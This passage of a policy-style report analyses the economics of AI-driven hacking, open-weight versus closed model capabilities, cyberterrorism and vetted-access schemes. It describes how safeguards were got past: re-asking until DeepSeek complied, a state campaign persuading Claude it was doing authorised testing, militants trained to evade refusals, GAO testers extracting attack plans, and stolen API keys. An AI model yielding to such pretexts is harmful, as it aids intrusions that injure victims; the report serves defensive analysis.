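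Victims can also reduce $G$. A company with good backups has little reason to pay a ransom. Fortune (2026) reports that in July the security company Sysdig described what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, although Google's analysts had not seen a fully autonomous attack as of early September. A later version of the same ransomware targeted trained AI models on company networks. Such models are expensive to train, and their owners may not have backups.

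### When defenders pay for every search

Once someone has written a virus scanner, running it on one more machine costs almost nothing, so a company can protect all its machines. Attackers had no equally cheap way to carry out a skilled intrusion. Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, that defenders could lose this advantage. The most capable AI costs money every time it runs, and it does better the longer it runs. The cost of using it for defence therefore grows with the attack surface, which is everything an attacker could reach. An attacker can spend heavily on a small part of that surface.

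Suppose a company has 5,000 programs and machines, and a thorough AI search of each one costs $168. If one in 50 has a flaw that such a search would find, an attacker who searches 50 of them can expect to find one flaw for $8,400. The company has to spend $840,000 to find all 100, and may have to repeat the search when a better model comes out.

Falling prices give defenders only limited help. Withers notes that the price of any given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but developers still charge tens of dollars per million tokens of output for their newest models. A company that waits a year can search everything with today's model at a tenth of the price, but by then attackers will have a newer model.

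Withers thinks AI tends to help defenders slightly, but he gives more space to the case that it helps attackers because the consequences would be serious. His argument matters most when attackers are well funded, and only if longer runs keep producing better results. AISI has since found that they do on hacking tests, up to the largest budgets it tried. But the bills have been small so far. For example, AISI's search of its own research platform cost £150.

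### Whether the bigger spender wins

Shortly after AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) argued that the owner of a system must spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will, since the model was still improving at 100 million tokens. Breunig compared this to proof of work, the method by which Bitcoin miners compete to do the most computation, and wrote that "You don't get points for being clever". Attackers will stop only when the search costs more than the exploit is worth, so the market value of an exploit determines how much the defender must spend. Willison (2026) concluded from this that companies have a strong economic incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews.

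Breunig probably put the price of one Mythos Preview attempt much too high, at $12,500, or $125 per million tokens. AISI's figures work out at about 85 cents per million for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2.30 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mythos Preview is more expensive, but most of the difference probably comes from his pricing every token as newly written text, when rereading the working history costs far less. His argument about relative spending could still be right at the lower price, but it rests on a test with a planted chain of flaws, where there was always something left to find.

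The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, objected that proof of work is the wrong analogy. A miner who keeps calculating will eventually find a valid answer, but a model that keeps searching the same code will eventually have followed every path it can, and then only a more intelligent model can find more.

Sanfilippo's example is the OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found, which he thinks a weak model would miss however often it ran. To find it, a model has to connect a missing check, a number that overflows and code that runs when its author assumed it never would. When he tried a small model, it flagged the missing check without identifying why it mattered. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they no longer invented problems but still couldn't find the real one. He concluded that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter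 more than the number of processors.

The results from Zero Energy fit his view, since success there came with newer models. Spending still matters when both sides have the same model, at least until both run out of new paths to try. Withers observes that the models with the strongest hacking skills took a great deal of computing power to train. Someone with enough processors could therefore train a better model as well as run an existing one for longer, though training takes time and expertise.

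Defenders can also share their costs. Either side pays only once to find a flaw. The software's maker can send the same fix to a million customers for almost nothing, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately, find something worth taking and turn it into money. The agents that attacked PaperCut users gained full control of very few of the organisations they entered.

Breunig expects open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, to remain important. Some programmers would rather have AI write private replacements for the shared packages they use, but he argues that the companies that depend on a package can together spend more on securing it than any one of them could spend on its own version. If 10,000 companies each paid $100, they could fund a $1 million search for flaws. A company with a private version might afford only $5,000, which an attacker could match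 more easily.

Breunig concedes that a flaw in a popular package is also worth more to attackers, who will search harder for it. The budgets for attack and defence then both grow with the number of users, but users usually stand to lose more than attackers stand to gain. Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone report in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the WannaCry worm caused more than $4 billion in losses and collected about $250,000 in ransom. Users could afford to outspend attackers on almost any popular program, but each user is better off if the others pay. That may be why PHP, which most websites use, has so few paid staff.

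### Who holds the computing power

The leading AI laboratories have the best models, some of them unreleased, and enough computers to run many copies at once. The largest known attack by cooperating agents, the July break-in at Hugging Face, came from a laboratory's own test.

States can buy computing power or take control of it. Withers describes dozens of Chinese government-backed projects on automated ways to find and exploit flaws. But computing power may not be the main limit on the strongest states. A panellist quoted in Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* said that state hackers can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, and that they are limited mainly by their intelligence about the target. AI could help small countries more, many of which can't match today's criminal gangs.

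Anyone with a payment card can rent a capable model through a cloud service. A thousand runs at $168 each would cost a criminal gang $168,000, and almost no gang could afford a million. The provider can also monitor customers and close their accounts. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved models that their developers host and control.

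Someone who steals a company's cloud login can run models at the company's expense. The thief's cost $c$ is then close to zero, so almost any attack meets the profit condition. But the thief loses access when the company notices the bill or the provider notices the activity, so stolen accounts suit short bursts of work better than long campaigns. Hijacked home computers are a poor substitute because few can run a large model.

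### How far downloadable models trail

A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account that a provider could close. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

In July, AISI compared such models with earlier closed ones, which users can reach only through their developers. On individual hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier. On cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost 28 cents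 per task, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

AISI warned that open-weight models might not keep pace with the sudden improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The American government's testing body, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes ran only a few tests.

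Two tests reported in November suggested a smaller gap. In one, the AI-testing company Vals had models break into two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on WIRED. In the other, the Israeli security company A Security planted flaws in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

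| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | Kimi K3: 17 | Most capable US models: 28.5 |
| Full control of a browser component, 41 known flaws | Kimi K3: 0 | Most capable US models: 20 on average |
| Vals, share of goals reached | DeepSeek: 73%, at $2 to $3 a run | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak: 81%, at $17 to $46 a run |
| A Security, planted flaws found per run | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 93%, at $0.81 a flaw | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86%, at $9.54 a flaw |

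The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to depend on how hard the task is. Open-weight models do nearly as well as closed ones at finding ordinary flaws in websites, but they fall well behind at turning a browser flaw into full control of the browser. That fits Sanfilippo's view that a weak model cannot make up for missing skill by running longer. A Security did not test the strongest closed models, and its cost figures leave out parts of the system, so a full scan would cost more.

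In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a November analysis for Epoch AI, Barry estimated that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. If the lag stays between four and seven months, then in spring or summer 2027 criminals could download a model able to solve Zero Energy. Defenders with access to the best closed models have until roughly then to find and fix the vulnerabilities such a model would exploit.

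For attacks on small firms, price may matter more than the lag. At $2.50 a run, attacking a firm that would pay $20,000 breaks even if one run in 8,000 succeeds.

### Organisations that will not adopt AI in time

Murphy and Stone cite a forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on computer security in 2025, but much of that money protects a minority of companies. They call the rest, which have old software and few security staff, trailing-edge organisations. A British government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used a second proof of identity at login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

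Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble, because there were more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals to attack them, and most went unnoticed. The small firm in the profit calculation was one of these companies. With cheap AI hackers, the number of skilled criminals no longer limits how many companies can be attacked.

Equifax shows how slowly such an organisation can change. Years before the 2017 break-in, an audit found eight deficiencies in how it installed patches, including that it had no accurate list of its own systems. When the government warned Equifax about the flaw the attackers later used, staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. An AI tool that kept track of the company's software might have found that application. But Equifax would still have had to buy the tool, connect it to its systems and act on the results,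 and it had already failed to carry out the audit's recommendations.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain the advantage once both sides invest enough. Murphy and Stone object that many defenders will not invest that much. A change that helps defenders on average can therefore harm most of them. In an invented example, AI halves the number of breaches at 100 large companies and quadruples the number at 900 small ones. A breach costs a large company $10 million and a small one $500,000.

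| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches at large companies | 20 | 10 |
| Breaches at small companies | 27 | 108 |
| Losses of large companies | $200 million | $100 million |
| Losses of small companies | $13.5 million | $54 million |
| Total losses | $213.5 million | $154 million |

Total losses fall by more than a quarter, but there are two and a half times as many breaches, and losses quadruple for the group that contains nine in ten companies. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, expects something similar. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reports that he predicted "quite a painful correction" for companies that can't use AI to defend themselves, followed by a far better situation overall. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports that the British minister Liz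 Kendall warned in an open letter in April 2026 that criminals would target companies of every size and go where defences were weakest.

Trailing-edge organisations will get some protection without doing anything, because large software makers will use AI to fix products that small firms also use. This will not protect software a firm wrote itself, or products it never patches. A firm also cannot safely wait until attacks become common. Murphy and Stone point out that many others would then be trying to hire the same few security experts, and that modernising a large company's systems can take years. Attacks also harm people who have no say in a company's security spending, such as customers whose details criminals sell.

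### What holds attackers back besides cost

Computing power is only part of what a crime costs. A thief who has locked a company's files still has to negotiate a ransom and launder the money. If that work costs $h$ for each successful attack, the condition becomes

$$p(G-h) > c$$

If $h$ is $5,000, the small firm that would pay $20,000 is still worth attacking at any chance of success above 1 in 89, but a corner shop that would pay $4,000 is not, even if computing power is free. Golden Gate Institute notes that when automation makes one step of an attack cheap, the remaining steps become the limit. An AI system that could also negotiate and launder money would lower $h$, which would make the corner shop worth attacking too.

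A panellist told the institute that when a cheap new exploit appears, ransomware gangs scan the whole internet for vulnerable organisations and run out of victims within a couple of weeks. Each attack also gives defenders a chance to notice the method and block it everywhere, so an attacker who has spent heavily on a zero-day may save it for a valuable target. If AI makes zero-days cheap to find, attackers will have less reason to save them.

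Some attackers hold back because they fear the response. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. Police have arrested hackers who travelled abroad, and governments that tolerate hackers sometimes restrain them to avoid trouble with other countries. States are also cautious because their own systems are vulnerable to retaliation.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken this deterrent. Investigators often identify attackers by the tools they reuse, the hours they work and the habits visible in their code. An AI hacker can write new tools for each attack and work around the clock. Investigators will develop other methods, but probably not immediately. Restraint is also harder to maintain among many small attackers than among a few large gangs. Even attackers who want to avoid provoking a government can misjudge the damage they will cause. After the 2021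 attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of petrol across the American South, the hackers said they had not meant to cause such disruption.

The difficulty of cashing out protects only against attackers who want money. WannaCry earned about one dollar in ransom for every $16,000 of damage, but that would not have mattered to an attacker whose aim was to cause damage.

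## Whether terrorists would gain from AI hackers

Terrorists are attackers of that kind, and they could afford the few hundred dollars that a capable AI run costs. Yet terrorist groups have done very little harm by hacking. Whether AI hackers would change that depends on what has held the groups back.

### What counts as cyberterrorism

Dorothy Denning, then a computer scientist at Georgetown University, gave a much-cited definition of cyberterrorism to a committee of the US Congress in May 2000. She described it as unlawful attacks, or threats of attack, against computers, networks and the information in them, meant to intimidate or coerce a government or its people for political or social ends. She added that the attack should cause violence against people or property, or at least enough harm to generate fear. An attack that caused a plane crash, contaminated water or severe economic loss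 would qualify, but one that was mainly a costly nuisance would not.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has used a narrower definition, which requires violence against non-combatants by "subnational groups or clandestine agents". Others are much broader. The National Conference of State Legislatures, an American organisation that supports lawmakers, includes website defacement and even terrorists' use of the internet to exchange information.

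Suppose an extremist group disables a city's parking-payment system for a week and puts its manifesto on the screens. The attack is cyberterrorism under the broad definition, but it involves no violence, and Denning would probably call it a nuisance. If the group caused an explosion at a chemical plant by hacking the plant's computers, all three definitions would apply.

Most writers treat attacks by governments as sabotage or war rather than terrorism. But state hackers often pose as independent activists, so the public may not know for months whether a government was behind an attack.

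### What terrorists, states and criminals have done

Few attacks, if any, count as cyberterrorism if the term requires death or injury. In 1998 Tamil separatists flooded Sri Lankan embassies with about 800 emails a day for two weeks. In January 2015 supporters of Islamic State took over the Twitter and YouTube accounts of the US military's Central Command. Later that year Ardit Ferizi, a hacker from Kosovo, stole the personal details of about 1,300 American military and government staff and gave them to Islamic State, which published them with a threat to kill the people listed.

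In April 2015 a group calling itself the CyberCaliphate carried out a more damaging attack, which took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for hours. French investigators later traced the attack to Russian hackers.

No terrorist group is known to have killed anyone by hacking. States have carried out much more serious attacks. Besides Stuxnet, the best-known is the attack of December 2015 on Ukraine's electricity network, which cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence. Criminals have also hurt people without meaning to. In June 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, which processes blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

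### Why terrorists have rarely hacked

Skilled hackers are scarce, and damaging intrusions used to take people with years of experience, who could earn good money in legal work or in crime. A terrorist group had to find some it could trust who shared its cause.

Physical attacks are also cheaper and more certain to work than cyberattacks. Maura Conway, a terrorism scholar at Dublin City University, has argued that a car bomb is easier to organise than a cyberattack of similar effect. Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* similarly argues that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable, adaptable technology to sophisticated inventions.

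Conway adds that a bomb attracts more attention than a cyberattack. A power cut may look like a technical fault, and the group then has to convince people that it was responsible. This explanation is less certain than the other two. In experiments by Daphna Canetti, Michael Gross and colleagues, people who watched news reports of cyberattacks felt stress and anger similar to the effects of conventional terrorism, even when nobody died. These experiments can't show how a whole population would react over months, but they suggest that cyberattacks could serve a terrorist's purpose.

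AI hackers mainly ease terrorists' shortage of hacking skill. They also make hacking cheaper relative to violence, but not necessarily more reliable, since a group that wants an attack on a particular day can't be sure its agents will have succeeded by then. They don't make computer failures more frightening than bombs.

### How much a wider pool of attackers matters

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Let $H$ be the number of hostile groups, $a$ the share able to carry out a serious cyberattack, $t$ the attempts that each able group makes in a year and $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

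$$H \times a \times t \times s$$

Suppose one of 100 hostile groups is able to attack. If it tries once a year and succeeds 20% of the time, there is one successful attack every five years on average. Suppose AI then makes 20 of the groups able to attack, while better defences halve the success rate to 10%.

| Situation | Able groups | Attempts per able group a year | Success rate | Successful attacks a year |
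|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| AI makes more groups able | 20 | 1 | 20% | 4 |
| Defences also improve | 20 | 1 | 10% | 2 |
| Each group can also try ten times as often | 20 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
| Defences improve, but able groups mostly prefer bombs | 20 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 |

In the third row, each attempt is half as likely to succeed, but there are ten times as many successful attacks. To get back to 0.2 successful attacks, defenders would have to cut the success rate to 1%. In this example, AI could help defenders more than attackers in every contest and still increase cyberterrorism.

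As the last row shows, much depends on motive. If terrorist groups have avoided hacking because they prefer violence, making them better at hacking changes little. It is hard to tell from the past record whether they lacked skill or interest, because in either case there would be no cyberattacks to study.

### Who attacks with AI now

Spies and criminals ran the best-documented AI-assisted hacking campaigns. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that relied on Claude. Human operators still chose the targets and approved the important steps. They got Claude to cooperate by telling it that it was doing authorised tests for a security company.

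Since then, anyone has been able to download a kit that does similar work. ARTEX, released in July 2026, is a free program for penetration testing, the legal practice of breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses. It directs several AI agents through an intrusion and connects to whichever outside model the user chooses. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used it since at least August and that some had gained privileged access to a victim's systems in under three hours. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), attackers mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek that showed no safeguards when the user described the work as testing.

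iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives details of the known campaigns.

| Attacker | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, a group aligned with China | Over 2,250 customers of a backup service | At least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | Over 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least 9 compromised |
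| A South Korean gang; police arrested seven suspects | Over 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker | Three South Korean banks | Data on about 67,000 people exposed |

Some accounts of the first campaign overstate it. The 2,250 figure counts customers whose systems the attackers tried to enter, whether or not they succeeded, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). In the two campaigns with figures for both attempts and successes, the attackers are known to have breached about 4% to 7% of targets, or 171 victims in total.

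None of these attackers is a terrorist group, and they seem to have wanted money or information. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, but two of its four users were established espionage groups, so ARTEX is weak evidence that novices can do this. The Russian-speaking attackers who broke into network-security devices are better evidence, since Amazon judged their skills to be limited.

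A terrorist group could get the kit. The creator removed it from GitHub on 8 October because of the abuse, but copies and a paid edition remain available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, although they could not tell how many belonged to criminals.

### What terrorists use AI for

The most detailed evidence comes from 57 interviews that Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both main factions used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, for help with weapons and explosives, tactics, security and reviews of past attacks. The reported uses did not include hacking.

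Specialist units managed the accounts and subscriptions and relayed questions and answers between commanders and the models. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State supplied laptops and taught selected commanders how to get past the models' refusals. When a provider blocked one account, trained users switched to another.

The study did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and it relies on the memories of people who had left the group. Interviewees described stronger explosives and better-planned raids by smaller units. According to tportal's *Alati koje koristite svaki dan postali su oružje*, Google disputed part of this, saying that Gemini's answers were too general to enable real misuse. Even so, the interviews show that an armed group in a remote region could organise itself to use AI. A unit that already manages accounts and trains commanders could add a hacking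 kit with much less effort than recruiting hackers once took.

The evidence from Europe and North America concerns individuals and small cells. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, examined twelve violent plots in which plotters had used chatbots in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). It studied how they used AI to prepare attacks and left out propaganda, which other researchers had already documented among both jihadists and the far right.

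In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested four chatbots. They asked two for help with a mass-casualty bombing and two for help with an attack on the electricity grid that would cause economic harm. All four refused at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards and had a plan from each within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The GAO judged the plans largely viable.

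The grid plans are the most relevant to hacking, because an attack on a power network is the standard example of cyberterrorism. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that both plans were for physical attacks on substations. That fits the view that violence is easier than hacking, but the GAO withheld its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbots or the investigators chose the method.

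The test was also too small to support statistical conclusions. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports errors in the plans, including inaccurate maps and a date that did not match the intended event. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search, and the GAO had not compared the two.

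In a larger test, the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put nearly 2,400 prompts to 27 models. The prompts were based on real terrorism cases and covered subjects such as bombs, weapons and propaganda. About a third of the responses gave significant help, according to LBC's *AI chatbots pose 'national security threat', warns expert*. An open-weight model with its safeguards removed answered every request.

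Researchers who study terrorism mostly expect gradual change. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier without suddenly transforming terrorism. In Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, Graig Klein of Leiden University calls AI a "force multiplier" that is more likely to improve existing methods than to produce new kinds of attack.

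These studies contain no confirmed case of terrorists hacking with AI, but most of their evidence is too old to be very reassuring. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews from summer 2025 and early 2026. Mythos Preview completed AISI's company network in April 2026, and ARTEX appeared in July, so the former Boko Haram members interviewed could not have described using these tools. Chatbots were also good at answering questions about weapons some time before AI agents could carry out whole intrusions.

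### Why machines are harder targets than data

An attacker who wants to hurt people through an industrial system has much more to do after breaking in than a thief who only needs to copy files.

Suppose the AI hacker that copied engineering plans from the fictional water company now tried to make the town's water dangerous. It would have to reach the controllers that run the pumps, which may be on a separate network, and work out what each setting does at this plant. Physical limits might still stop it; for example, the pump that adds a chemical may be too small to deliver a harmful amount. The change would also have to last long enough to cause harm, and staff who test the water might notice it.

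Computing power helps least with the later steps, because an agent can't test them on a copy of the plant as it can test an exploit on a copy of the software. Mistakes are also easy to notice. In 2017 hackers who had got into the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant accidentally shut the plant down, which led investigators to them. AI models have made progress on the network part, and one solved AISI's simulated industrial network, Cooling Tower, in May 2026. Such a simulation can't reproduce every safeguard and operator at a real plant.

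In an invented example, an attacker has a 50% chance of reaching the controllers, a 20% chance of finding a harmful setting, a 5% chance that the physical safeguards fail and a 20% chance that staff do not react in time. The chance that all of this happens is

$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.001$$

or one in 1,000. An AI hacker that always reached the controllers would only double that. But an operator with enough computing power could attack 1,000 plants and expect to harm people at two of them, provided that the plants' weaknesses differ and the first attacks don't put the rest on guard.

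### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French shops and raised the temperatures. Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026) reports at least 15 fires and says the attackers disabled automatic alerts. Food losses ran to tens of millions of euros, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026). The hackers also reached several small hydroelectric plants, but French officials called the effects moderate.

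France blames Shahid Kaveh, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Iran denies it. If France is right, this was sabotage by a state, but its purpose resembles that of terrorism. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations described that purpose as "sowing panic in Europe" in The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026). The same attack by a non-state group would probably meet Denning's threshold because of the fires and economic loss.

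The attackers do not seem to have needed AI. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* says that the controllers, many of them old and unpatched, were reachable over the internet. Security researchers had found flaws in a related product two months earlier. In 2023 the same Iranian unit got into controllers at American water facilities, many of which still had their default passwords.

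The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless said on 12 November that the attackers had used a Chinese AI model, as The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* reports. He gave no public technical evidence. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the matter, correctly emphasises this in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*. An AI agent could have helped to find hundreds of exposed controllers or learn their settings, but a small human team could also do either.

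This case weakens the claim that lack of skill has held terrorists back. Crude attacks on neglected industrial equipment have been possible for years, yet no terrorist group is known to have carried one out on this scale. Most groups were probably not very interested, which fits the last row of the earlier table better than the third. But interest can change. Before October, a group looking for publicity had little reason to think of freezers. Such groups have since seen a crude attack bring weeks of news coverage and a diplomatic crisis.

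The damage was also mostly to property. When hackers later reached refrigeration equipment that stored French blood supplies, staff quickly noticed the rising temperature and corrected it. A US government advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), describes a similar campaign against American water, energy and local-government sites that caused disruption and financial loss in only a few cases.

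### Terrorists with a lot of computing power

Some terrorist groups have had enough money to pay for a very large number of AI runs. Researchers at King's College London estimated Islamic State's 2014 income at roughly $1 billion to $1.9 billion.

It would be harder for a terrorist group to use that much computing power unnoticed. Boko Haram's units could switch accounts to ask a few questions, but a provider is much more likely to notice thousands of long hacking runs. Stolen accounts are one way round this. IBTimes UK reported that Amazon's decoy machines recorded ARTEX agents searching for login keys to commercial AI models and using stolen keys to pay for further searches. A group could avoid the provider altogether by downloading a model, but to run thousands of copies it would have to obtain and hide the machines.

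A group that overcame these problems would probably gain most by disrupting many poorly defended places at once. AI agents suit that work because they can search for neglected devices in thousands of towns without understanding any one device very well. A single attack that kills many people would still require detailed knowledge of one plant, and the plant's physical safeguards would have to fail.

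A government could also supply what a group lacks, including computing power, intelligence about targets and a model that never refuses. Shahid Kaveh already claims its attacks under the names of invented activist groups. If a state gave the same tools to a real group, investigators would find it very hard to tell that group from an invented one.

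## How AI-enabled cyberterrorism could be prevented

To attack with AI hackers, a terrorist group would need a capable model, time to use it unnoticed, and vulnerable targets whose failure would hurt or frighten people. Governments and companies can try to deny the group each of these, and they can threaten to punish it.

### Restricted and vetted access

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company let eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source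 security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Restricting access to a model keeps it from terrorists only if the developer controls who can use it and nobody else offers a comparable one. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos without authorisation on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). Nothing suggests that these people were terrorists, but a terrorist group with a sympathiser at a contractor that has access could get in the same way.

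Anthropic's lead over rival developers was also short. It had expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a comparable model, but within weeks Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version, so terrorists still could not freely use such a model, but keeping it from them now depended on two companies instead of one.

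On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview, with added safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 automatically sends risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. The company said its tests had found no universal way past the new safeguards, but CyberScoop notes that researchers have consistently found ways around those of older models.

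Both companies relax some safeguards for people who can show that they do defensive work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the company's three levels of access with React2Shell, a flaw that already had a public fix. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit. With the access given to vetted defenders, it wrote one but would not try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group under stricter checks, built a tool for attacking live websites and used it to break into a test server.

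Since October, Anthropic has also had three levels of access. Applicants have to prove who they are, describe their work and meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The company may refuse an organisation if it can't confirm the organisation's identity, or if local law might force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic reviews applicants for the highest level together with the US government. Individuals can get only the lowest level.

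A terrorist would probably find it easier to steal a vetted user's login than to pass these checks. Anthropic has therefore given users at the lowest level until 15 December to adopt login methods that resist phishing.

### What a four-month head start buys

Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start until someone publishes an open-weight model with similar skills. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC estimates from AISI's reports that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading models.

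Anthropic's 22 May update on Project Glasswing, published 45 days after the launch, gives figures for the speed of repair. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. After outside experts checked a sample of its findings, Anthropic estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 genuine serious flaws. The company had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75.

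At that pace, maintainers would patch about 200 of the 3,900 in four months, or 5%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some patches. According to its update, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If maintainers fixed every report in two weeks, only the speed of reporting would limit them, and they would patch about 1,270 flaws, or a third.

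Owners then have to install the fixes. Suppose 1,000 machines run one of these programs and their owners take 38 days on average to install a patch, the repair time that Synack measured. Suppose also that an unpatched machine has the same chance of getting the patch each day. The table shows how many machines would have the patch when the head start ends.

| Maintainers publish the fix on | Machines patched by day 122 | Machines still open to attack |
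|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | 940 | 60 |
| Day 60 | 800 | 200 |
| Day 100 | 440 | 560 |
| Day 130 | 0 | 1,000 |

If owners took an average of three days to patch instead of 38, a fix published on day 100 would reach all but about one machine in time. A four-month head start therefore mainly helps owners who patch quickly.

Companies can repair their own code much faster. Anthropic reports that customers of its scanning tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, though it did not say how severe the flaws were. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

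Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing the details. The company says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk.

Defenders get a new head start whenever developers restrict access to a better model, but this does not help the owners of equipment that no longer gets patches.

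### Watching for misuse

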